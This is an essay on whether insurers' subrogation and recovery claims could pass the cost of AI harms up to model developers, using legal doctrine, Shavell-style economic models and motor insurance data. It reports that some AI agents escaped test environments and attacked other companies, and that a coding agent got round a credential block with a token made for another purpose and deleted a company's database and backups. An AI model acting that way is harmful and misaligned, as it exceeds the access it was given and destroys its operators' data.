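# Whether insurer subrogation can push safety incentives upstream to AI model developers

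## What subrogation is and how it would apply to AI

Subrogation is the right of an insurer that has paid a loss to take over the insured's claim against whoever is legally responsible for it. The doctrine developed in the English Court of Chancery and spread to other common-law countries, and civil-law systems have close equivalents. After a car crash, for example, a driver's own insurer pays for the repairs, then seeks the money from the at-fault driver's insurer. In the case of AI, an insurer could pay a victim quickly and then seek the money from the company that trained the model. It is much less clear whether that company would face enough of these claims to change what it spends on safety.

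### From payment to recovery

A business suffers a loss and reports it to its insurer. An adjuster checks that the policy covers the loss and calculates the amount, and the insurer pays that amount minus the deductible (the first part of the loss, which the policyholder bears). Once it pays, the insurer acquires the policyholder's existing legal claim, up to the amount it has paid. Its recovery staff then look for anyone else who caused the loss, secure the evidence and send a demand. Often the party at fault has liability cover, so its insurer replies and the two sides settle. If they don't, the insurer that paid for the loss can sue.

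The party at fault owes the same damages even if the victim had insurance. In the United States, the collateral source rule generally keeps evidence of insurance payments out of the trial, on the theory that a wrongdoer should pay the full cost of the harm. Subrogation then stops the victim from collecting twice.

The claim the insurer takes over depends on the kind of policy. First-party insurance, such as health, property and cyber policies, pays for the policyholder's own loss. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a study with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, argues that businesses that build or deploy AI agents need both. An agent that wipes its owner's database causes a first-party loss, but if it wipes someone else's, the victim's first-party policy and the owner's liability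 policy can both apply. Whichever insurer pays may then want to recover the money from someone further up the supply chain.

If the victim's insurer has paid, it uses subrogation. A liability insurer usually has a claim for contribution instead, because its own policyholder was at least partly responsible. When several parties are liable for the same harm and one has paid more than its share, that party (or its insurer) can collect the excess from the others. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, shows how this might work for AI. Every frontier developer in the chain would be liable to the victim for the whole harm, and the developers would then split the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. But the bill's strict liability applies only to catastrophic harm, so it would do little for ordinary commercial losses.

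A legislature can also give a payer its own recovery right and exempt that right from some of subrogation's severe limits.

### What the insurer inherits

Through subrogation, the insurer acquires only the rights that the insured had against the third party. The third party can raise any defence it could have raised against the insured, and the insurer gains nothing from a claim that was already worthless to the insured.

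Two recent cyber cases, compared in a commentary by two insurance lawyers (Claims Journal, 2026), show how much an insurer's recovery depends on the rights it takes over. In one, *Axis v. Barracuda*, Zoll Medical bought email services from Fusion, which bought archiving technology from Barracuda Networks. A breach at Barracuda exposed health information about Zoll's customers, who sued Zoll. After a round of settlements, Fusion's insurer, Axis, held both Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda, and it lost on both. Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, and the federal appeals court described the relationship as at best that of an "independent contractor's independent contractor". Fusion did have a contract, but it had failed to include a provision limiting Barracuda's liability to third parties, which was a condition of the deal. The structure is the same when a business buys a service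 from an integrator that uses a developer's AI model, with the business in Zoll's place, the integrator in Fusion's and the developer in Barracuda's.

In *Travelers v. Blackbaud*, the policyholders were nonprofits that had contracted directly with Blackbaud, a software company. After a ransomware attack on Blackbaud, the nonprofits paid for their own investigations, and their insurers reimbursed them and sued Blackbaud. Delaware's Supreme Court revived the suit in February 2026 and let the insurers plead their claims in aggregate. Aggregate pleading could also help insurers pursue recovery claims over AI, because it makes small claims worth bringing, but only if the underlying claims are good.

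The insurer also inherits the victim's problems of proof. According to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026), many tort scholars think the opacity of AI decision-making will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove negligence or a product defect. An insurer has more money and experience than most victims, which may help with the expense of proof but doesn't make the model less opaque.

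Three further rules decide whether a valid claim is worth anything to the insurer:

- **It cannot claim against its own insured.** Otherwise a policyholder would be paying for its own cover. The rule can also protect people who never bought the policy: a supplier with bargaining power may ask its customer to add it to the customer's policy as an additional insured, after which the insurer generally can't recover from that supplier for a loss the policy covers.
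- **In many places the insured must recover its whole loss first.** Many US states apply some version of this "made whole" rule, though policy wording can sometimes displace it. English law treats the deductible differently. The House of Lords decided in 1992 that it comes last in the queue, since the policyholder had agreed to bear it. None of this matters if the defendant pays in full. If the case settles for half, the order of payment may decide whether the insurer had any reason to bring it.
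- **The insured can sign the right away.** In a waiver of subrogation a business gives up, before any loss, claims that its insurer could otherwise have taken over. A cap on the supplier's liability does part of the same work.

Contracts affect both an insurer's right to recover from an AI vendor and its access to evidence. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that recovery depends on the chain of contracts, the vendor's liability caps, and which records the vendor will produce after an incident. A customer that accepts a low cap and doesn't require the vendor to keep logs gives up much of its insurer's case, probably without considering the insurer.

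### The chain from developer to bystander

A model developer trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. An integrator builds a product on it by writing the standing instructions, connecting the model to tools and data, and perhaps training it further for a particular job. A deployer uses the product in its business. One company can fill several of these roles. The product can affect the deployer's customers and also bystanders, who never chose to deal with the deployer. Incidents involving bystanders have already occurred. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (August 2026) described disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies, without reported damage.

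Many companies deploy AI models, but just three developers account for over 80% of deployments, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. This concentration is an advantage for recovery claims because insurers would face the same few defendants repeatedly and could reuse what they learned about one model in the next case. Those defendants would also be able to fix faults in their models, and many customers would benefit from each fix.

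The difficulty is showing that the developer was at fault. Trout and colleagues explain that to separate a failure of the underlying model from a failure of the engineering around it, an adjuster would have to rerun the prompts on the bare model, check any additional training data for errors, review what the system retrieved, and make sure the integrator's instructions weren't encouraging bad outputs. They are discussing policy exclusions, but an insurer seeking recovery from a developer would need much the same evidence. They also expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work. If they are right, that is a serious problem for using subrogation to push safety incentives upstream, because ordinary claims are supposed to supply the steady pressure on developers.

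An incident in April 2026 shows how each company involved in an AI failure could blame another. A coding agent from Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. By the founder's account, which Leung and colleagues retell, the agent hit a credential problem in a test environment, searched the code for a workaround, found an access token created for another purpose, and used it to delete the live data in nine seconds. The backups were deleted too, because the hosting company, Railway, kept them in the same storage volume. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the data was later recovered, but only after some 30 hours of disruption to the business. The agent had reportedly broken explicit instructions, which suggests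 a fault in the model, but the token also allowed far more deletion than its purpose required, and Railway's storage design let a single command delete both the data and its backups.

Courts have given little guidance on how to divide the blame. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that senior figures around the US administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted to use existing liability law to discipline AI developers. Legal experts cited in the article said there were few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes damage. In one of the few early rulings, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held a deployer, Air Canada, responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds.

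### Pay first, recover later

Under the proposal, a first payer compensates the victim without waiting for anyone to settle who was responsible. Recovery claims then shift the cost upstream.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, comes close to this design. He compares ordinary liability for harm done by AI agents with no-fault schemes, which pay without asking who was to blame, and then considers hybrids. One of his models is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims when the responsible party can't or won't pay and afterwards pursues that party for the cost. (The fund is mainly a backstop to liability, whereas a true first payer would step in every time.)

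Haykel keeps the second step because of moral hazard. If a collective fund pays for the damage and nobody tries to recover the money from developers, they may underinvest in safety. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly told a California working group on frontier models that insurance without liability won't make companies bear the costs they impose, and *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance can settle who pays but not who is responsible. So unless a pay-first system adds another incentive, such as a levy that varies with each developer's safety record, nearly all of its deterrent effect on developers has to come from recovery claims. If those claims are rare, the system will compensate victims but give developers little reason to invest in safety.

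The victim's own insurer could pay first without any new law. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that many cyber and general liability policies already cover AI risks. But cyber policies are mostly written for security events, such as an intrusion or a stolen password, and an AI agent can do damage with access that someone deliberately gave it. The head of one specialist AI insurer told Reuters that cases involving such access are harder.

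The deployer's liability insurer could pay instead, but it ordinarily does so only once its policyholder appears legally responsible, which brings back some of the delay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) suggests avoiding this for AI legal advice by letting users claim directly from the service provider's insurer, which would pay for defined categories of error without litigation over fault.

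The remaining option is a compulsory scheme with contributions set by law, which could also include a statutory right of recovery. It could cover people who have no insurance. Haykel worries that nobody has the loss data needed to set contributions for such funds, and that harms from AI agents vary far more than oil spills or vaccine injuries do.

### A $400,000 loss

An invented case makes the parties concrete. A procurement firm uses an AI purchasing agent to order supplies for its customers. An integrator built the agent on a developer's model. While trying to clear a failed order, the agent deletes one customer's stock and supplier records, along with the backups. The customer loses $400,000, mostly from interrupted business. Its cyber insurer accepts the claim and pays $350,000, after a $50,000 deductible, and can now pursue:

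- **The procurement firm**, as deployer. It has a contract with the customer, and it let the agent hold credentials that could delete records. This is the easy target, and the firm probably has liability insurance.
- **The integrator**, which chose the agent's tools and could have required human approval for deletions. It probably has no contract with the customer.
- **The model developer**, whose model decided to delete the records. It is the furthest from the customer, and the insurer would have to trace the loss to the model itself.
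- **The company that hosted the records**, if it stored the backups where a single command could reach them.

The insurer wants to recover its $350,000 and has no particular reason to care which party pays. If the procurement firm's liability insurer settles, the first insurer closes its file. The cost then reaches the developer only if the procurement firm's insurer seeks contribution from the integrator or the developer, and perhaps only if the integrator's insurer then makes a further claim. Each step is a separate dispute with its own contract and lawyers, and at any step a party may decide that the remaining sum isn't worth pursuing.

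Other industries have used versions of this arrangement for decades, so much of the argument depends on things that people can measure. These include how often insurers bring recovery claims after paying for losses that someone else may have caused, and how much those claims cost compared with what they recover. We can also measure how much of the money comes from the product's maker rather than from the party most immediately involved in the accident, and whether makers change their products after they pay.

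## Economic models of insurance, recovery claims and safety spending

Records of how often insurers recover money are of little use without a model of how a developer would respond to having to pay. Economists usually begin with the accident model in Shavell's (2005) *Liability for Accidents*. A company chooses an amount x to spend on precautions. Its expected harm H(x) is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage an accident would do. Spending more reduces H(x), but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of spending for society minimizes the total, x + H(x). If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it bears this whole total, so self-interest leads it to choose that level.

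A company that expects to pay only a fraction s of the harm minimises x + s × H(x) instead, and spends too little. If s is 25%, for example, it will turn down any precaution that prevents less than $4 of harm per dollar spent. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives two ordinary reasons why liability's incentives weaken: victims may not sue, and the company may be unable to pay in full. Recovery through a chain of insurers and suppliers adds several more reasons.

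### The developer's cost share

Suppose that harm from an AI model costs its developer money only through recovery claims. The developer's cost share is then roughly

s = c × p × w × a × m

where

- c is the share of the loss that insurance covers;
- p is the chance that the insurer pursues the developer;
- w is the chance that it wins;
- a is the share of the fault that falls on the developer;
- m is the fraction of the money left after contract caps and settlement discounts.

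Multiplying five fractions gives a small number even when none of them is small. If each is 80%, the cost share is only 33%.

The formula is rough. Insurers pick the claims they expect to win, so a low p will tend to come with a higher w. The formula also omits the developer's own legal costs, which Shavell counts as part of the incentive to take care, and the lawsuits that some victims will bring themselves, so s underestimates the total pressure on the developer. But c has to be an average over all the harm the model does. A well-insured business might have 87.5% of its loss covered, but if half the harm falls on people with no insurance, c drops to about 44%.

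Developers may buy liability insurance of their own, but Shavell finds that this mostly preserves their incentive to be careful. If the liability insurer can see how careful the developer is, it sets a premium that matches the expected claims, so the developer pays in premiums what it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. If the insurer can't see this, full cover becomes a bad deal, and the developer will generally buy partial cover and keep some of the risk.

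### Which claims an insurer would bring

In the example of the purchasing agent that deleted a customer's records, the insurer paid $350,000 of a $400,000 loss. The following numbers are illustrative. If the insurer has a 50% chance of winning against the developer (w = 0.5), the developer bears 40% of the fault (a = 0.4), and caps and discounts halve what remains (m = 0.5), each dollar of claim is worth 10 cents. If a case against the developer costs $200,000 to bring, the claim must exceed $2 million to justify it. The $350,000 claim has an expected recovery of only $35,000, so the insurer will settle with the procurement firm and the loss will stay downstream.

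Pooling similar claims can make recovery worth pursuing. A hundred claims add up to $35 million, with an expected recovery of $3.5 million, so the insurer could spend ten times as much as it would on a single claim and still come out $1.5 million ahead. If pooling didn't raise the cost at all, six claims would be enough to cover it. Pooling helps because the insurer may need to do the most expensive task, working out whether the model itself was at fault, only once.

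But the failures have to be alike. A hundred deletions that involve different credentials, instructions and backup arrangements may be a hundred separate cases, each with its own argument about fault. The claims also have to be held by either one insurer with a large share of the market or several willing to cooperate.

An insurer deciding whether to sue has no reason to consider deterrence, and Shavell shows that its decision can therefore be far from what is good for society. In his example, an accident causes $100 of harm and is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care, and society loses $100. If the injurer knew that victims would sue regardless, it would spend the $1, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be $4. Small AI claims could easily be like this,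 since the developer can fix a fault once for all its customers while each customer's insurer considers only its own claim.

There can also be too much litigation. Car accidents account for about half of all tort litigation in the United States, and Shavell suspects that drivers take care mostly because they fear injury or prosecution. If he is right, much of that litigation is waste, even if each claim is profitable for the person bringing it. A large volume of recovery claims is therefore weak evidence that the claims make anyone safer.

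### How much the developer would spend

A developer's safety spending depends on its share of the cost of harm, s, and on how much harm the spending prevents. Suppose that expected harm is $100 million × e^(−x), where x is safety spending in millions of dollars, so that each extra million removes about 63% of the remaining harm. The developer minimises its total cost, x + 100s × e^(−x). At the minimum, the last dollar of safety spending saves exactly a dollar in claims, which gives x = ln(100s). If s is below 1%, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar in claims, so the developer spends nothing.

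In a pessimistic case, the insurer covers 87.5% of the loss (c = 0.875) and pursues the developer one time in ten (p = 0.1). If the other three factors keep the same poor values as before, the cost share is about 0.9%. In an optimistic case, c is still 0.875, but p is 0.9, w is 0.7, a is 0.6 and m is 0.9, and the cost share is about 30%.

| Cost share | Safety spending | Expected harm left | Total |
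|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 30% | $3.4 million | $3.4 million | $6.8 million |
| 100% | $4.6 million | $1 million | $5.6 million |

In the pessimistic case, the first million dollars of safety spending would prevent $63 million of harm, but it would save the developer only about $550,000. So it doesn't spend the million. (The model leaves out reputation, regulation, and the developer's own wish not to hurt people. The zero means that recovery claims add nothing to whatever the developer would do anyway.)

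Raising the frequency of claims, p, reduces expected harm the most. Raising p alone from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the cost share to about 8% and cuts expected harm to $13 million. Setting w, a and m to their optimistic values while p stays at 0.1 increases the cost share to only 3.3% and leaves expected harm at $30 million.

The finding that a 30% cost share works nearly as well as 100% depends on the assumption that safety is cheap. If removing 63% of the harm takes $10 million rather than $1 million, a developer with a 30% share spends $10.9 million and leaves $34 million of harm, while a fully liable one spends $23 million and leaves $10 million. The cost share at which a developer starts to spend on safety is lower when expected harm is higher, so small shares matter more for companies whose models are widely used. With expected harm of $1 billion and the original $1 million figure, even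 the 0.9% share would lead the developer to spend $2.2 million and cut the harm to $114 million.

These figures also assume that the developer pays the same share however careful it has been, as under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that meets the legal standard pays nothing, which gives it more reason to comply. If the standard is the ideal $4.6 million, a developer with a 30% share can fall short and reduce its combined spending on safety and claims to $4.4 million, so it still prefers to be slightly careless. Once the share exceeds about 37%, complying is cheaper, and the developer spends the full $4.6 million on safety.

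So a negligence rule could lead developers to take perfect care even if recovery were quite incomplete, provided courts knew the right standard and could see whether the developer had met it. Under strict liability, Shavell points out, courts need to observe only the harm. Negligence also does not limit the amount of a risky activity, because liability gives a developer that has met the standard no reason to limit how widely it deploys its model.

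### When subrogation adds deterrence and when it moves money

Suppose the customer who lost $400,000 would have sued the developer anyway. Subrogation then changes who collects the money, and the developer's incentive stays where it was. Whether this is the right comparison depends on how the law treats a victim who already has an insurance payment. The collateral source rule keeps the developer's bill at the full loss, whatever the customer's insurer has paid. Some legislatures have replaced it with an offset, which deducts the insurance payment from the damages. For a developer that is wholly at fault and pays in full, the three arrangements give:

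| Rule | Developer pays | Customer receives in all | Insurer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral source rule, no subrogation | $400,000 | $750,000 | $0 |
| Offset | $50,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Subrogation | $400,000 | $400,000 | $350,000 |

Gomez and Penalva (2015), in *Tort reform and the theory of coordinating tort and insurance*, analyse these three systems under an imperfect liability regime. They find that under strict liability the offset gives the injurer a weaker incentive to take care than the other two systems do, and that only subrogation also gives victims the right incentive to buy insurance. Under negligence, an offset can lead victims to insure fully and not sue, which leaves the injurer with no incentive to take care. That seems likely here too, since a victim would not spend $200,000 to recover the last $50,000 of a loss. The offset looks much cheaper to run than subrogation,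 though Gomez and Penalva think the savings may be smaller than they appear.

Subrogation deters better than an offset, but it improves on the collateral source rule only if insurers bring claims that victims wouldn't. Polinsky and Shavell (2017), in *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance When Suits Can Be Brought*, show why they would. Suppose a $400,000 claim has a 60% chance of success and costs $200,000 to pursue. The expected profit is $40,000, but a small business that sues has a 40% chance of losing $200,000 on top of its original loss, and may well decline. An insurer with thousands of claims can ignore that risk and consider only the expected profit. In their model, a cautious victim sues only if the expected profit exceeds some positive threshold, while an insurer brings every claim with a positive expected profit. Subrogation therefore adds the claims whose expected profit falls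 between zero and that threshold.

Customers like this arrangement because the insurer's expected profits from litigation reduce their premiums. Polinsky and Shavell focus mainly on this benefit, and say only briefly that the extra suits increase both deterrence and litigation costs. They add that insurers can probably litigate more cheaply than victims, partly because insurers have already investigated the loss to pay the claim.

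The benefit may extend to people who have no insurance. De Mot, Depoorter and Faure (2016), in *The Multiplication Effect of Legal Insurance*, study policies that pay for a victim's lawsuit. A careless party can't tell before an accident which potential victims hold such policies, so the policyholders' willingness to sue protects everyone. A developer that sells one model to all its customers would have similar difficulty making it safer only for the insured ones.

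None of this strengthens the developer's safety incentives if the insurer's profitable claim is against somebody else. If the procurement firm's insurer pays, money moves from one insurer to another, and both spend staff time on the claim. The procurement firm may be more careful with credentials next time, but the developer pays nothing.

### Letting insurers own the whole claim

Some scholars want to give insurers far more power to sue. Reinker and Rosenberg (2006), in *Improving Medical Malpractice Liability by Allowing Insurers to Take Charge*, say the malpractice system costs over $20 billion a year and does little to deter malpractice. High litigation costs keep most strong claims from being pursued vigorously, while weak ones get filed because defendants will pay small sums to settle them. *Improve Medical Malpractice Law by Letting Health Care Insurers Take Charge* (2021) puts the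 lawyers' share of malpractice litigation spending at roughly two-thirds.

Reinker and Rosenberg propose removing the limit on what an insurer can recover. At present, an insurer that pays $50,000 in medical bills can claim back only $50,000, even if the patient's full claim, including pain and suffering, is worth ten times that. Under unlimited subrogation, the patient would assign the entire claim to the health insurer in advance, in return for lower premiums. Health insurers would then face the doctors' liability insurers across thousands of cases. Reinker and Rosenberg expect these repeated dealings to discourage health insurers from filing junk claims and liability insurers from stonewalling good ones. Eventually the two sides might agree on a private system for settling claims.

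Rosenberg (2002), in *Deregulating Insurance Subrogation*, argues that an insurer that owns all its customers' claims, and keeps everything it wins, will invest more in proving them than someone who owns a small share. This applies directly to AI, where evidence about a model's behaviour is expensive and useful in many cases. *Twenty-First-Century Insurance and Loss Distribution in Tort Law* also recommends "full subrogation", after finding that none of four versions of the collateral source rule reconciles tort law's deterrent purpose with how badly it spreads losses.

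Unlimited subrogation would add little to a developer's cost share for business losses. The insurer in the example already has 87.5% of the claim, and giving it the rest would raise the optimistic cost share from 30% to 34%. The increase could be much larger for personal injuries. If pain and suffering makes up half the damages, an insurer limited to its own payments can pursue at most half the claim, and removing the limit might double the cost share. It would also make more claims large enough to be worth bringing.

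Reinker and Rosenberg consider two possible problems, that patients with nothing to gain won't help with the case and that juries will have less sympathy for an insurance company, and think neither is serious. I expect cooperation to be more of a problem with AI, since the customer holds the logs and may depend on the supplier its insurer wants to sue. Polinsky and Shavell note that policies already require customers to cooperate, and that a share of the proceeds would motivate them better.

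### Dividing a recovery that falls short

A share of the recovery may not be worth its price to the customer, though, if the wrongdoer can't pay the full judgment. In *Subrogation and Insolvency*, Sykes (2001) uses simple models of the insurance contract that a well-informed customer with partial insurance would choose in this situation. He finds that paying the insurer first, the reverse of the "made whole" rule, is often better, because the customer pays a higher premium for the right to go first and that may be a poor way to buy extra cover. He concludes that courts should not override contracts that put the insurer first.

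Polinsky and Shavell disagree with much of Sykes's analysis. Policies leave part of the loss with the customer because full cover would make customers careless. But if a court finds that somebody else caused the loss, the customer's carelessness wasn't the problem, so giving the customer a share of the damages improves its cover without weakening its incentives. They say Sykes assumed that the danger of carelessness was the same whether or not the suit succeeded, which they find implausible. In their own model, the customer receives a share of the damages.

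Both analyses ask what is best for the policyholder, but the order in which the customer and insurer are paid also affects deterrence. Suppose the developer offers $200,000 to settle the $400,000 loss. If the customer is paid first, it takes $50,000 and the insurer gets $150,000. If the insurer is paid first, it gets the full $200,000. An insurer that expects to spend $160,000 on the case will bring it only if it is paid first. The developer pays the same amount in any case that goes ahead, but more cases go ahead when the insurer has the first claim. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that an insurer that has to share its winnings will drop some suits that are worth bringing overall.

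Contractual caps on a developer's liability create the same kind of shortfall as insolvency, and will probably come up much more often for ordinary commercial losses. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) covers parties that can't pay for the harm they cause, which for developers is mainly a concern when the harm is catastrophic.

### Paying for insurance twice

Geistfeld has a more basic objection to making AI companies liable for more harm, which is that many victims already have insurance. His view may carry some weight with courts because he is the Reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. He is responding to the usual answer to the problem of proof, which is to make companies that sell AI strictly liable to victims and let them pass the cost on through insurance. A patient harmed by a medical AI has health cover. If the AI company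 must also carry liability insurance for the same injury, customers pay for two policies, one through their own premiums and one through the price of the product. Strict liability might therefore reduce accidents and still leave customers worse off, if the extra insurance costs more than the extra safety is worth.

Subrogation stops the victim from collecting twice, but it removes only part of the duplication. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that administrative expenses take up 30% to 40% of the premium in most insurance markets. At 35%, a customer pays about $154 to insure $100 of expected loss. If the developer is also fully liable and buys liability insurance on the same terms, and victims keep both payments, customers pay about $308, directly and through product prices, for $200 of compensation on a $100 loss.

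With subrogation, the first insurer gets its $100 back and has to charge customers only $54 for its expenses. The developer's policy still costs $154, so the total is $208. Subrogation therefore eliminates the double payment of $100 but leaves a second layer of expense of $54, plus whatever the first insurer spends on recovery. At a 30% cost share, the second layer is about $16. A developer large enough to go without liability insurance could avoid some of this expense, but would still have to deal with the claims.

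Geistfeld's objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, because the remaining expense is justified only if it improves safety enough. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, recoveries worth 30% of the harm would cost another 30% of the harm in administration, and expected harm would have to fall by about 23% to break even, before counting what the developer spends on precautions. Insurers that settle claims in bulk should be able to recover for less. In the cheap-safety example, harm falls by 97%, well above the break-even point. If developers didn't respond at all, the entire administrative expense would be wasted.

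Franzoni's model gives some support to both sides. He finds that under strict liability, when insurance is costly to both parties, damages should be lower than the harm only if victims can insure more cheaply than injurers, which he thinks is plausible. If that holds for AI, the ideal cost share is somewhat below 100%. But expensive insurance also makes prevention more valuable, because preventing an accident avoids the cost of handling a claim. When courts set the standard of care under negligence, he would have them mark up the benefits of a precaution by the victim's insurance costs, which supports more spending on safety.

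The alternative is to rely on victims' own insurance without pursuing recovery claims. The drawback, as Logue explains in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, is that health and disability insurers don't adjust a person's premium for exposure to AI products, so a customer who chooses a dangerous product pays no more for insurance than one who chooses a safe one. For physical injuries, Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay regardless of fault.

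In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil and Arnold explain why requiring companies to buy liability insurance wouldn't be enough by itself either. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so premiums stop reflecting the risk if gaps in the law, safe harbours, federal preemption or underenforcement prevent claims. In terms of the formula, a mandatory policy would give a developer with a 0.9% cost share a 0.9% incentive, less expenses.

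They also worry least about excessive litigation when the events that trigger liability are clear and rare, as with extreme risks, and most when those events are common and injuries often happen even though everyone took proper care. This is awkward for subrogation, because recovery claims are strongest when losses are common. An insurer can pool its claims for a thousand lost databases, but some of those databases would have been lost even with a perfectly good model. If insurers collect from developers for these as well, they raise the cost of AI without making it safer.

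### Dividing liability between developer and user

The discussion so far has assumed that only the developer can prevent the harm, but the procurement firm could have done so by withholding the credentials. If the developer pays for all the harm, the firm has less reason to be careful. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, examines this trade-off. In its model, a professional such as a doctor or engineer chooses between a safe action and a risky one that benefits him but may injure third parties. An AI system advises him. Its developer can pay to make it more accurate, but the professional can't see how much the developer has spent. He can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations.

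If the professional is liable, he decides correctly when to check and when to go ahead, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy. Buyers can't see the improvement, so they won't pay extra for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the errors. This corresponds to a developer cost share of zero, where insurers recover only from deployers, deployers take the right amount of care, and nobody improves the model.

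If the developer is liable, it invests in safety, but the professional makes worse decisions. Often he checks too little and takes too many risks because someone else will pay. Sometimes he is too cautious instead. A professional with a reputation to protect may realise that he won't bother to check the AI's advice if he isn't liable, and so may decide not to use the AI at all.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user should be liable only when getting him to check is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to do without checking, the developer should be liable. During the transition, in their model, a better baseline technology can do harm by discouraging checks that are still worthwhile, and better human checking can lead the developer to invest less in accuracy.

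It isn't obvious how this applies to AI agents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database worked too fast for anyone to check it. But precautions such as narrower access tokens and separate backups remain useful even when the model is very reliable, so care by both parties will probably matter for a long time.

The paper also considers a compromise in which the user is liable unless he checked the AI's output, in which case the developer is liable. This further narrows the circumstances in which pure user liability is best, but it requires a court to be able to verify that the user checked. Ordinary fault rules do something similar. Shavell shows that if courts set the right standard of care for each side, comparative negligence gives both the right incentives. They split the loss when both are careless, and when only one is careless, that one pays for all of it. A developer that expects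 its customers to take proper care should therefore expect to bear the whole loss if it is careless. This makes the developer's share of the fault, a, different from the other factors in the formula, because a low a may simply reflect a careless deployer, while a low p or m lets a careless developer avoid liability.

Recovery claims wouldn't be needed in one case. De Chiara and colleagues describe an earlier model by Hay and Spier (2005) in which making users solely liable works perfectly well if users can pay for the harm and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. Users will then pay more for a safer product because it saves them money on claims. If deployers and their insurers could measure how often each AI model causes losses, developers would have to compete on safety even if no insurer ever sued them. When users can't pay in full, making the manufacturer liable for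 the shortfall may be desirable.

A developer can also take on liability voluntarily, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can work as a commitment. Customers can't see how much Microsoft has spent on avoiding infringement, but they know it will have to pay if it hasn't spent enough.

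## Motor insurance: recovery in practice and under self-driving laws

In the models above, a developer's cost share depended most on how often insurers pursued it. Motor insurers in the United States send millions of recovery demands a year and collect the money cheaply, but they mostly claim from other drivers' insurers and rarely from carmakers. Self-driving cars could change this because they have no driver to blame. Germany and Britain have passed laws under which a motor insurer pays the victim of a self-driving crash and can then claim from the manufacturer.

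### How much motor insurers recover

Verisk, a data company, gathers claims records from US insurers. According to its *2024 Executive Insights* (2024), subrogation recovered 14% of what insurers paid on collision claims between spring 2019 and spring 2024. Collision claims are for crash damage to the policyholder's own car. They averaged $5,329, so insurers recovered about $750 per claim.

The final figure will probably be higher, because a recovery generally takes nine to twelve months and the money for the latest crashes had not yet arrived. The figure for 2019 was 18.5%. Verisk also has no data for Massachusetts, one of the three states with the highest recovery rates in Ward Group's *Massachusetts, California and New Jersey Top List* (2012). Automotive Fleet (2007) reported an older trade survey in which motor insurers recovered 29% of what they paid. But the participants made up only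 27% of the industry, and insurers that volunteer for a survey about recovery may be better at it than most.

These percentages don't measure p, the chance in the earlier formula that an insurer pursues a good claim, because the payments include crashes that the policyholder caused, where there is usually nobody to pursue. If other drivers were responsible for half the damage, a 14% recovery rate would mean that insurers recovered 28% of what they could have claimed. The total number of motor claims is an even worse guide. Insurance Journal (2026) puts US personal motor claims at 31.6 million in 2025, but many of those will have been for hail, theft or broken glass.

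Insurers also overlook claims they could have brought. Praxis Consulting's *Praxis Analyzes Auto Subrogation Performance with New Industry Benchmark Study* describes a 2016 survey in which 40% of insurers never reviewed closed files for missed recoveries. Adjusters received little training in spotting them. Insurers that reviewed their files thoroughly raised their recovery ratios by an average of 10%. Praxis sells recovery services, so it has a reason to overstate the problem. Still, if insurers miss claims against other drivers, they will probably miss more claims against a model developer, whose part in a loss is much harder to see.

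Insurers spend little on the claims they do bring. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported Ward Group research that put the expense at about 11% of the money recovered on collision claims. At that rate, an insurer would spend $38,500 to recover the $350,000 it paid in the purchasing-agent example, compared with the $200,000 assumed earlier for a case against the model's developer.

### Arbitration between insurers

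Motor claims are cheap to settle partly because insurers built their own system for settling them. Arbitration Forums, a not-for-profit founded by the industry in 1943, runs the largest such system in the United States. Its members filed 1.1 million arbitration disputes and 2.3 million subrogation demands in 2025, together worth almost $27 billion, according to its *About Us* page. These totals cover all kinds of insurance, but motor claims probably make up most of them. In 2007, more than 80% of the disputes involved car collisions, according to Claims Journal's *Arbitration Resolves Record $2B in Inter-Insurance Company Disputes* (2008).

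A typical claim starts when the insurer sends the other driver's insurer an electronic demand with the repair bill and other evidence attached. The other driver's insurer can pay, deny that its driver was at fault, or dispute the amount, for instance by pricing the repair with cheaper parts. If the two can't agree, the first insurer files for arbitration. Ward Group found that about 20% of recovery files went to arbitration.

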